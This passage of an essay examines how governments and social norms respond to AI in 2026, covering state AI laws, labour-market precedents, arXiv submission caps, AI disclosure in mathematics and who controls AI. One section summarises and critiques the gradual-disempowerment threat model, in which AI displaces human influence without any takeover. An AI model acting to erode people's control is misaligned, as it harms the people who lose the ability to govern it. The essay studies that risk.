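The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national framework. This is plausible for disclosure, because a company that publishes a safety plan for California has published it for everyone. The laws give states much less control over whether a company releases a dangerous model. The laws' main sponsors seem to agree that the laws are not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety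 Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and asked the labs to slow down together in the meantime.

The federal government has tried to stop some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later the White House wrote to Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

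### What Congress has not passed

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, though its members had proposed many. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", giving the government a clear legal basis for an order like the one of 12 June. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to oversee it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these and about a dozen others.

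The longest-running dispute is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year ban instead (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Technology companies want a single set of national rules. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In November the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

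Regulation is deadlocked despite having support. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all asked for it in writing, and officials privately admit that a completely hands-off approach is untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. But the three executives want different kinds of oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, with reviews that start out voluntary. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but to pass a law they will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

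### How long workers waited after the China shock

All of these measures concern dangerous or badly designed AI. The best-studied precedent for how governments might respond to job losses is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. It put many factories out of business while making goods cheaper for nearly everyone.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how Chinese imports affected American jobs. They compared commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Some zones specialised in goods that China later exported in large quantities, such as furniture, and others did not. American demand could also affect imports, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rising productivity. They attributed about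 a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

Most workers did not move to growing industries or other towns, although many economists had expected them to. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the growth in import competition had levelled off by about 2010, but that the worst-hit places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), by the same economists and others, found that the number of jobs in these places eventually recovered. But the new jobs, often in low-paid services, went mainly to young people and immigrants, and few former factory workers took them.

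The United States already had a programme for such workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress had created in 1962 to pay for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. A group of workers had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether foreign trade had contributed to their losses.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was tiny compared with the damage. *The China Syndrome* estimated that for every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while total government payments rose by about $58 per person. The programme supplied 23 cents of that $58. Disability insurance supplied more than $8, which suggests that many people left the workforce instead of retraining.

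The evidence is mixed on whether the programme helped the workers it admitted. An official evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers four years later, partly because they had spent so long in training. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used a better method, based on the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others. Whether a borderline group got help therefore depended partly on who handled its case. Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end of that period. If he is right, the programme worked moderately well but reached too few people. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups expire in July 2022.

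### How pandemic relief arrived in weeks

The response to COVID-19 was very different. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. The Senate passed the CARES Act, a relief package worth about $2 trillion, by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and Trump signed it two days later. By mid-April the tax authority was sending payments of up to $1,200 per adult. The Act also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people, who normally cannot claim them. Although unemployment rose sharply, the poverty rate fell from about 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2020 on the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts government aid.

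This was possible because the tax authority already had many people's bank details and every state had an unemployment office. Lawmakers wanted to replace lost wages, but many of these offices had computers too old to calculate a different supplement for each person, so everyone received the same $600. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra (2020) calculated that 76% of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work.

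Acting quickly was expensive in other ways too. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits. Congress also created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to small businesses and forgave most of the loans if they kept their staff. Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23% to 34% of this money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders.

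### What workers displaced by AI can claim

There seems to be no federal benefit specifically for workers displaced by AI. All the measures for workers that Crowell & Moring listed in November 2026 were proposals. Senator Mark Warner has suggested a National Workforce Transition Fund to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. He and Republican Senator Mike Rounds have also introduced a bill to set up a commission that would identify ways for Congress to help workers.

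In the meantime, an American who loses a job to AI can claim the same help as any other unemployed person. Ordinary unemployment insurance replaces roughly half of previous pay, up to a limit, and lasts no more than 26 weeks in most states. The federal government also pays for some retraining for workers who lose their jobs, whatever the cause.

These programmes are badly suited to the harm that AI appears to have done so far. In the American payroll data, that harm falls mainly on young people whom firms did not hire. A graduate who never gets a first job usually has no right to unemployment insurance, because it depends on past earnings. This is an example of what Liu calls distributive lag.

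Another problem with copying Trade Adjustment Assistance is that somebody would have to decide which job losses were due to AI. Economists with millions of payroll records cannot yet separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and changes in education, so an official with one company's file would struggle. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that report mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. This helps a little, but the answers depend on employers' honesty, and layoff notices don't cover people a company never hired.

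### What separates fast from slow

Governments acted quickly when they already had legal powers or working offices to use. The Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter because Congress had already given it control over exports, even if the letter stretched that power. The EU had to write a new law and then wait for standards. A visible crisis also helped. Mythos and the pandemic both alarmed politicians within weeks, whereas Chinese imports closed factories one at a time over many years.

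It is also easier for governments to deal with a few companies than with many. The government stopped Fable 5 with one letter, but it could not direct how millions of employers use AI that way. Pandemic relief was manageable even though it reached most of the population, because officials had few individual decisions to make. They sent nearly the same payment to everyone below a certain income, without asking who had lost work or why. Trade Adjustment Assistance, by contrast, required an investigation for each group of workers.

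Finally, politicians have to agree on what they want. In March 2020 almost all of them wanted to keep households solvent while businesses were closed. They have no similar agreement about AI and jobs. Some want to slow automation, some want to tax it and compensate workers, and others expect new jobs to solve the problem. The EU's missing standards show that agreement on the aim is not enough when the details are difficult, but without agreement there may be no law at all.

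AI's effects on employment have so far resembled the China shock more than the pandemic. They are gradual, hard to attribute to a single cause and spread across many employers. If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, Congress would probably send money within weeks, as it did in 2020. A slow loss of entry-level jobs is easier for the economy to absorb, but the workers affected may get less help.

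### Cannot or will not?

People who say governments are too slow for AI usually mean that governments cannot keep up. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed his state's law, he instead said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. If leaders succeed within weeks of deciding to act, the earlier delay was probably a choice rather than an inability to keep up.

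On this test, much of the American delay was a choice. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had set up reporting on powerful models. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he revoked. In May 2025, his Commerce Department also cancelled a rule that would have created an export category for model weights. A year later, it had to use a much less suitable rule to restrict Fable 5. The administration had to improvise partly because it had discarded these tools. It also chose to oppose Utah's bill.

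Even willing governments sometimes lack the means to respond. European leaders passed a law to regulate AI but lacked the standards to apply it on time. In 2020 Congress had the will and the money to replace people's wages, but not the computer systems to do it accurately. After the China shock, the government could have made larger payments to workers who lost their jobs, but nobody has found a reliable way to give a 50-year-old factory worker a new career that pays as well as the old one.

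The word "choose" also suits a president better than a legislature. A president who revokes an order has made a decision. Most members of Congress may want some law on frontier AI, but if no single version has enough votes, Congress does nothing even though nobody in particular chose that outcome. Members could still pass a law if they compromised.

The evidence suggests that how quickly governments can respond to AI depends on what they need to do. They can stop a company or send out money very quickly. They are much slower to build the expertise to judge a model, write standards that thousands of firms can follow, or move workers into new careers. This work takes years even when politicians support it, so a government that starts only after a crisis hits is choosing to respond late.

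## Do social norms keep up?

Where governments are slow, people can still govern one another through norms. For example, mathematicians might suggest that papers explain how their authors used AI. The suggestion becomes a norm when authors expect the explanation and referees send back papers that lack it.

Social norms can change faster than the law, because nobody has to draft a bill or wait for a court. They can also take much longer, because people follow old habits without thinking and some benefit from the old arrangement. People may also disagree about what is right. A legislature can settle a disagreement with a bare majority, but a norm needs broad acceptance among the people it applies to.

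### Why slow customs can be useful

Ogburn saw slow customs mainly as a source of trouble, but the American writer Stewart Brand thought they kept a society stable. In his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, he divided a civilisation into six "pace layers", from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. People experiment in the fast layers, while the slow ones preserve what has worked and restrain the fast ones. "Fast gets all our attention, slow has all the power," Brand wrote, in a passage quoted in *traction heroes ep 39 pace layers* (2026). He argued in *Pace Layering* that the contradictions between layers keep a civilisation healthy. The forecaster Paul Saffo called this friction "constructive turbulence", according to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*.

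If Brand is right, some of what people call lag is a safeguard. A university that redesigned its degrees for every new AI model would leave students unsure what their qualifications meant. But pace layers are a metaphor, not a tested theory, and they give no way to judge how slow is too slow. Brand's culture layer also leaves out customs that change quickly. Mathematicians have valued understanding for centuries, but they can start adding a paragraph about AI to their papers within a year.

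### How a minority can overturn a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many people it takes to change an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random. Both partners saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own pair's choices and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

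The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a different name. In five groups this minority made up less than 25% of the total and failed each time. By the last round, only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name. In the other five groups the minority made up between 25% and 31% and won over a majority every time. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

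A minority can win because players rely on recent experience. In the researchers' model, each player remembers roughly the last 12 meetings and picks the name that is most likely to match. Suppose 25% of the group always use the new name and everyone else uses the old one. Each player then has about a 1.4% chance, by a binomial calculation, of having heard the new name in at least seven of 12 meetings. Players who have heard it that often switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. With a minority of 15%, the chance falls to about 0.07%, and too few players switch to start a cascade.

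Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and people care more about real customs than about the name of a face in a game. Norms about AI also differ from the game because its players always gained by doing what others did, whereas an author who hides AI use may gain most when everyone else is honest. A committed minority can start a norm of disclosing AI use, but it probably won't last unless somebody penalises those who break it.

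### A flood of papers

Mathematics had to adapt unusually quickly in 2026. Many mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable research, but they do not referee it. Writing on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that the repository received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

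Much of the surge was recent. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions for January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. The September figure was therefore about 40% above the monthly average for January to August, although the time of year may explain part of that. Growth varied by field. Submissions to the repository's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider (2026). In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) first thought that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had nearly doubled in a year, but a reader pointed out that he might be counting papers by the date of their latest revision. Counted by original date, January submissions had risen from 544 to 617, or 13%.

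The repository changed its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) recounts:

- In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science.
- In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had previously been enough.
- In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it.
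- On 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month.

A legislature could not easily have acted this quickly. The private repository's managers did not need a vote to adopt the cap, and they could enforce it by refusing a third paper.

However, the cap did not reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. The cap still allows a total this high, because 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach it. A joint paper also counts only against the person who uploads it, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns uploading.

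One month is a short trial, and the total is not the best test of the cap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the repository's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and using up moderators' time, which delayed everyone else's work by days or weeks. The cap may have helped with that even though the total rose. Boboris called it a "stopgap" while the repository improves its tools and works out what authors should do.

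The May ban is harder to enforce. Maruccia (2026) reports that moderators need clear evidence, such as a chatbot's remark to the user that the authors forgot to delete, and that authors can appeal before the ban is final. The rule therefore catches only careless authors. Critics quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that staff could police so many papers.

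### Who has to admit using AI?

The repository's policy allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. To see how many did, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new papers in two branches of mathematics from 14 to 18 September 2026:

| What the paper said about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors used it for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
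| The authors used it only for other things, such as language or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| The authors did not use it | 6 | 3.9% |

About 40% of the papers therefore disclosed some use of AI. Disclosure had become common, but this figure doesn't show how many authors were breaking the rule, because those who disclosed nothing may not have used AI. De Bie thinks the true share using AI for mathematics was probably higher than 35%. The sample also covers only one week and two fields.

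De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, while others refused to name the model they had used. Polite requests like these spread a norm without a law by making it a little more awkward to leave the statement out.

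Journals can require statements about AI use instead of just requesting them. The publisher Springer told the editors of one journal that it would make these statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of 2026. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) urged all journals and conferences to require detailed ones. Editors can easily see when a statement is missing, but they have no reliable way to tell whether the statements they receive are true.

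### Who counts as an author?

Mathematicians have found it harder to agree about credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a group of them published on 2 June, calls on authors to disclose their tools and reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025. A smaller working group spent eight months drafting it and asked other mathematicians for comments. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed.

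Most publishers already refused to list AI tools as authors, on the grounds that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. But in May 2026, a paper on a famous geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős listed "OpenAI" as its only author. This did not plainly break the publishers' rule, because a company is not an AI tool. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof at the end. His point about fairness is reasonable, but listing only the company leaves no named person to answer for mistakes.

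A second declaration came together much faster. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to the way AI companies were treating such problems. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but complained that companies use problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve them to understand something. One of the medallists, Terence Tao, said the text had come out of a week of discussions and regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely, according to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*.

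The medallists' declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Tim Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, published an explanation of why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the declaration's objections would "not age well". He argued that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that relied on computers, and one famous classification theorem has a proof so long that no individual can fully understand it. Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but his history is right. It shows that standards can change, but it doesn't show that companies should decide how they change.

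The companies continued, and in October OpenAI published more mathematical results. Tao publicised a project in which volunteers add missing citations and clarify the proofs. That month the Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing money, tools and computing power. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) points out that the two companies are therefore helping to pay for the community standards meant to govern their own tools. In late October Torres still saw no consensus on credit or disclosure.

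Mathematicians therefore changed some of their practices within months, mainly what they upload and what they say about their methods. They did not settle what a proof is for or who deserves credit for one. Brand's theory predicts this, since those questions concern the slower part of culture. But part of the dispute is with companies that don't depend on mathematicians' approval. If a journal rejects OpenAI's paper, OpenAI can still publish it on its own website.

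### Students and their essays

When chatbots arrived, schools and universities already had a norm that students should do their own work. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found in its 2025 survey of about 1,000 undergraduates that 88% had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. Most used it for help such as explaining ideas or summarising articles, but 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

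Students seem to have adapted the old norm to AI rather than abandoned it. In late 2024 the Pew Research Center asked American teenagers when it was acceptable to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. It found that 54% approved of using it to research new topics, but only 29% approved of using it to solve maths problems and 18% to write essays. Teenagers seem to distinguish getting help from having the work done for them, much as their teachers might.

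Universities have the authority and the rules to control how students use AI, but they struggle to detect violations. In the British survey, 80% of students said their university's policy on AI was clear, and a university can fail or expel a student who breaks it. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted exam answers written entirely by AI in five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Markers failed to flag 94% of these answers, and on average gave them higher grades than real students received. Universities can return to supervised exams, but these are a poor test of the long, independent work that essays are supposed to teach.

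### Who can enforce a norm?

Public opinion is a weak substitute for an enforcer. An October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. This opinion is not yet a norm, because a nurse or an accountant can't tell from it what to do differently. People who hold it also can't easily penalise a company for moving too fast. They can refuse to use its products, but they may have little choice if their employer has bought them.

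Norms about AI can change within months when a respected body controls something that people need and can see whether they comply. The submission limit meets both conditions, so it took effect at once. The disclosure rule meets only the first, because a journal controls publication but cannot see how an author worked. Universities have the same problem with essays. Neither condition holds when mathematicians ask AI companies to change how the companies choose and publish results.

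Stronger enforcement would not remove every delay, because people also have to agree on what to enforce. Journals could immediately require every paper to have a named human author, but mathematicians would still disagree about how much credit that person deserved if AI had found the proof.

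## Is anyone in charge?

Journals can make mathematicians follow a rule because they control publication. It is harder to say who could make the AI industry follow one, partly because people mean different things by being in charge. Somebody could be in charge of AI in any of four senses:

- They can stop its development.
- They can choose its direction, meaning what companies build and what people use it for.
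- They hold legal authority over it.
- They are answerable for the results, meaning that somebody can demand an explanation from them and punish them or make them pay.

A ship's captain is in charge in all four senses. Nobody is in charge of AI in all four, as this rough assessment for late 2026 shows:

| | Can stop it | Chooses its direction | Has legal authority | Answers for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
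| Frontier labs | Their own work only | More than anyone else | Over their own products | In court, case by case |
| Investors | By withholding money | Indirectly | Through votes, which vary by company | They can lose their stake |
| Chip makers | They could slow it | Very little | None | Hardly at all |
| US government | At home | Partly | At home | To American voters |
| Chinese government | At home | Partly | At home | Not to voters |
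| International bodies | No | No | Almost none outside the EU | No |

The US and Chinese governments can each stop the labs on their own territory, but not the other's. The US government showed this in June 2026, when its order took two Anthropic models offline. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion.

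Chip makers come closest to being able to slow AI worldwide, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. But governments can restrict their sales. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

The labs have the most influence over what AI models can do, though no public process gave it to them. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading. The labs have less influence once they have sold a model, because an employer decides whether to use it to help junior staff or to replace them. Governments influence the direction of AI by funding it. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that China is putting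 vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

Investors showed their power in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal authority to remove him and no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares pressured the company, and Altman was back within five days.

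Anthropic has tried to protect itself from this kind of pressure. When it sells shares to the public, its seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and public shareholders together will have 49.9% (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). A separate trust elects most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and that shares meant for business partners carry almost no votes. In its filing, the company warns investors that its leaders may make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). The founders could therefore slow down without asking shareholders, but they answer to very few people. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year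 terms, which makes a board harder for outsiders to replace.

Fortune (2025) reported that when a CBS interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. The EU can fine companies under its AI Act, but no global body has similar powers over AI. Gabriela Ramos, who used to lead UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI, writes in Delo that the few countries with an AI ministry have not let it investigate or punish companies.

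### Can something happen that most people do not want?

In *No One Rules The World*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson responds to a question he kept hearing at his 79 talks about his book *The Age of Em*: how could the future it describes come about if most people would reject it? The book depicts an economy run by computer copies of human minds. Hanson thinks the question treats social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. When he asked what would prevent an unpopular future, most people suggested a revolution. But revolutions are rare and often fail, and the present world already has many features that majorities dislike.

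Hanson's explanation is that coordination is hard. People only dimly understand their options, and to act together they need large organisations, which are often weak, expensive and out of control. Each person finds it easier to pursue a local goal, even if most of them dislike the combined result. He thinks this is especially true of technology, which has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever everyone else thought.

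Suppose 50 organisations could each build a technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of choosing to build it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, even though any given organisation would almost certainly decline. If only five organisations could build it, the chance falls to 23%. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that many people can afford. Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, which should make restraint easier, but this advantage shrinks as cheaper models catch up.

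Hanson's rule has exceptions. Countries with very different traditions have restricted human cloning in similar ways, and governments jointly phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. His claim is about what has mostly happened, so these cases do not refute it, but they show that coordination sometimes works.

### Competition and the future

Hanson explains how an unwanted technology can appear. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether competition could push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", though it need not be a bad one.

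The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were often more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Nobody decided that the world should farm, and Stone Age people had no way to decide it together.

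Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle let people escape this kind of competition:

- A world government could ban a practice even though it gives an advantage to whoever adopts it.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
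- A strong defensive advantage would make territory so easy to protect that a community could ignore what its rivals did. A country that nobody could invade might choose to automate slowly and accept being poorer.

There has never been a world government. States do not coordinate on AI today, and doing so is difficult because they do not know each other's true strength and cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Defence is not strong enough for the great powers to feel able to ignore each other's weapons.

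The three conditions also give a way to estimate the risk. Suppose someone thinks a world government has a 20% chance, strong coordination has a 30% chance without one, and a strong defensive advantage has a 30% chance without either. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, their estimate of the chance of an evolutionary future must be at least 39%.

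That last assumption is open to doubt, because people often keep practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would give them more energy. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. Rich countries can afford to give up some output, and technology has changed too quickly for competition to eliminate disadvantageous practices. If growth eventually stops, both conditions could disappear. Advanced AI might also help people choose their future, for instance by enforcing laws faithfully for centuries, although a small group could choose those laws.

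### How people might lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. The argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, including management, better or more cheaply than people.
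2. In the economy, firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what those workers want to buy. As AI replaces workers, most people lose income and influence over what firms do.
3. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to keep them reasonably content. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to do so.
4. A culture that badly harmed its own people used to weaken itself, because people had to carry it on. AI can produce and spread ideas whether or not people are doing well.
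5. Each change encourages the others. Companies that rely on AI use their wealth to lobby for favourable laws, governments grant them to keep up with rival states, and AI-made culture makes the result seem normal.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power or even wanting it. They therefore think that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is not enough. They believe the loss of influence could become permanent, and could even end in human extinction if the economy stopped supplying what people need to live. They admit that nobody has a concrete plan to prevent this.

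*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports the third step with the example of rentier states, which rely more on oil revenue than on taxing their citizens' work. It states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. These two countries support the narrower claim that a government can more easily deny its citizens political power if it does not need their taxes. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already one when it found the oil. Countries that are democratic when AI arrives may have the same advantage.

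Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, partly because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, however, that people could keep these rights while losing the ability to use them. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save money, its staff get less practice at judging, until nobody can challenge the machine's decisions. Pensioners also have working children, and workers expect to grow old, so the treatment of pensioners doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

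### The weakest steps

The first step is a forecast, and employment figures up to late 2026 show nothing close to what it predicts. Critics have mostly accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and attacked the later steps.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make more copies of them until wages fall to little more than the cost of running the machines, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson concludes that a few people would become very powerful, rather than everyone losing power.

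Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. In the same discussion, one of his co-authors pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The co-author also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading labs. Anthropic's planned share sale will partly change that, but its public shareholders will receive part of the profits without gaining control of the company.

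They also disagree about whether the people at the top would lose power. Davidson cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would lose it if truthful AI advisers warned them in time. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, a world where everybody loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power. Kulveit thinks such people often serve their institutions more than they control them. His example is the British monarch, who can neither set nor spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. The history supports Kulveit's claim that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is poor evidence that they fail to notice the loss as it happens.

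Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The China shock counts against this, because its slow job losses got a much weaker response than the sudden losses of the pandemic.

Jedlička's broader criticism is that the theory includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that it shows a society heading for disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people who expect to lose from AI will organise against it, perhaps before it has done most of the damage. The new state laws and the mathematicians' declarations suggest that he is right to expect resistance. But resistance can fail. Lancashire weavers smashed power looms in 1826, and their trade declined anyway.

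The theory is therefore more convincing about most people than about everyone, because a few owners and officials could keep their power while the rest lost bargaining power.

### Is "no one" an excuse?

Other critics think that a few people are already in charge, and that saying nobody is in control helps those people avoid blame. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that powerful people with a persuasive vision determine the direction of technology. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who won great prestige by building the Suez Canal. He then chose to build a sea-level canal through Panama and persuaded investors to back it, although engineers had warned that the plan would not work there. About 22,000 people died before the project collapsed.

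Ramos writes in Delo that she and the economist Mariana Mazzucato asked a few years ago who is responsible when AI goes wrong, and that the question is still unanswered even after the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. She points out that executives at the meeting were calling for a halt while racing to build more powerful systems. Houser (2026) argues in *The Other AIs* that awe at the technology benefits its makers because it attracts funding and makes them look less accountable than ordinary manufacturers.

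These critics are right that the leaders of the labs make real choices. A company can decide to build a tool that helps nurses instead of one that replaces clerks, and it can't blame a rival for every such decision. But Lesseps ran the only canal company in Panama, so the digging would probably have stopped if he had changed his mind. There are several AI labs, and if the chief executive of one turned against AI, the others would carry on.

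### Is order without a director better?

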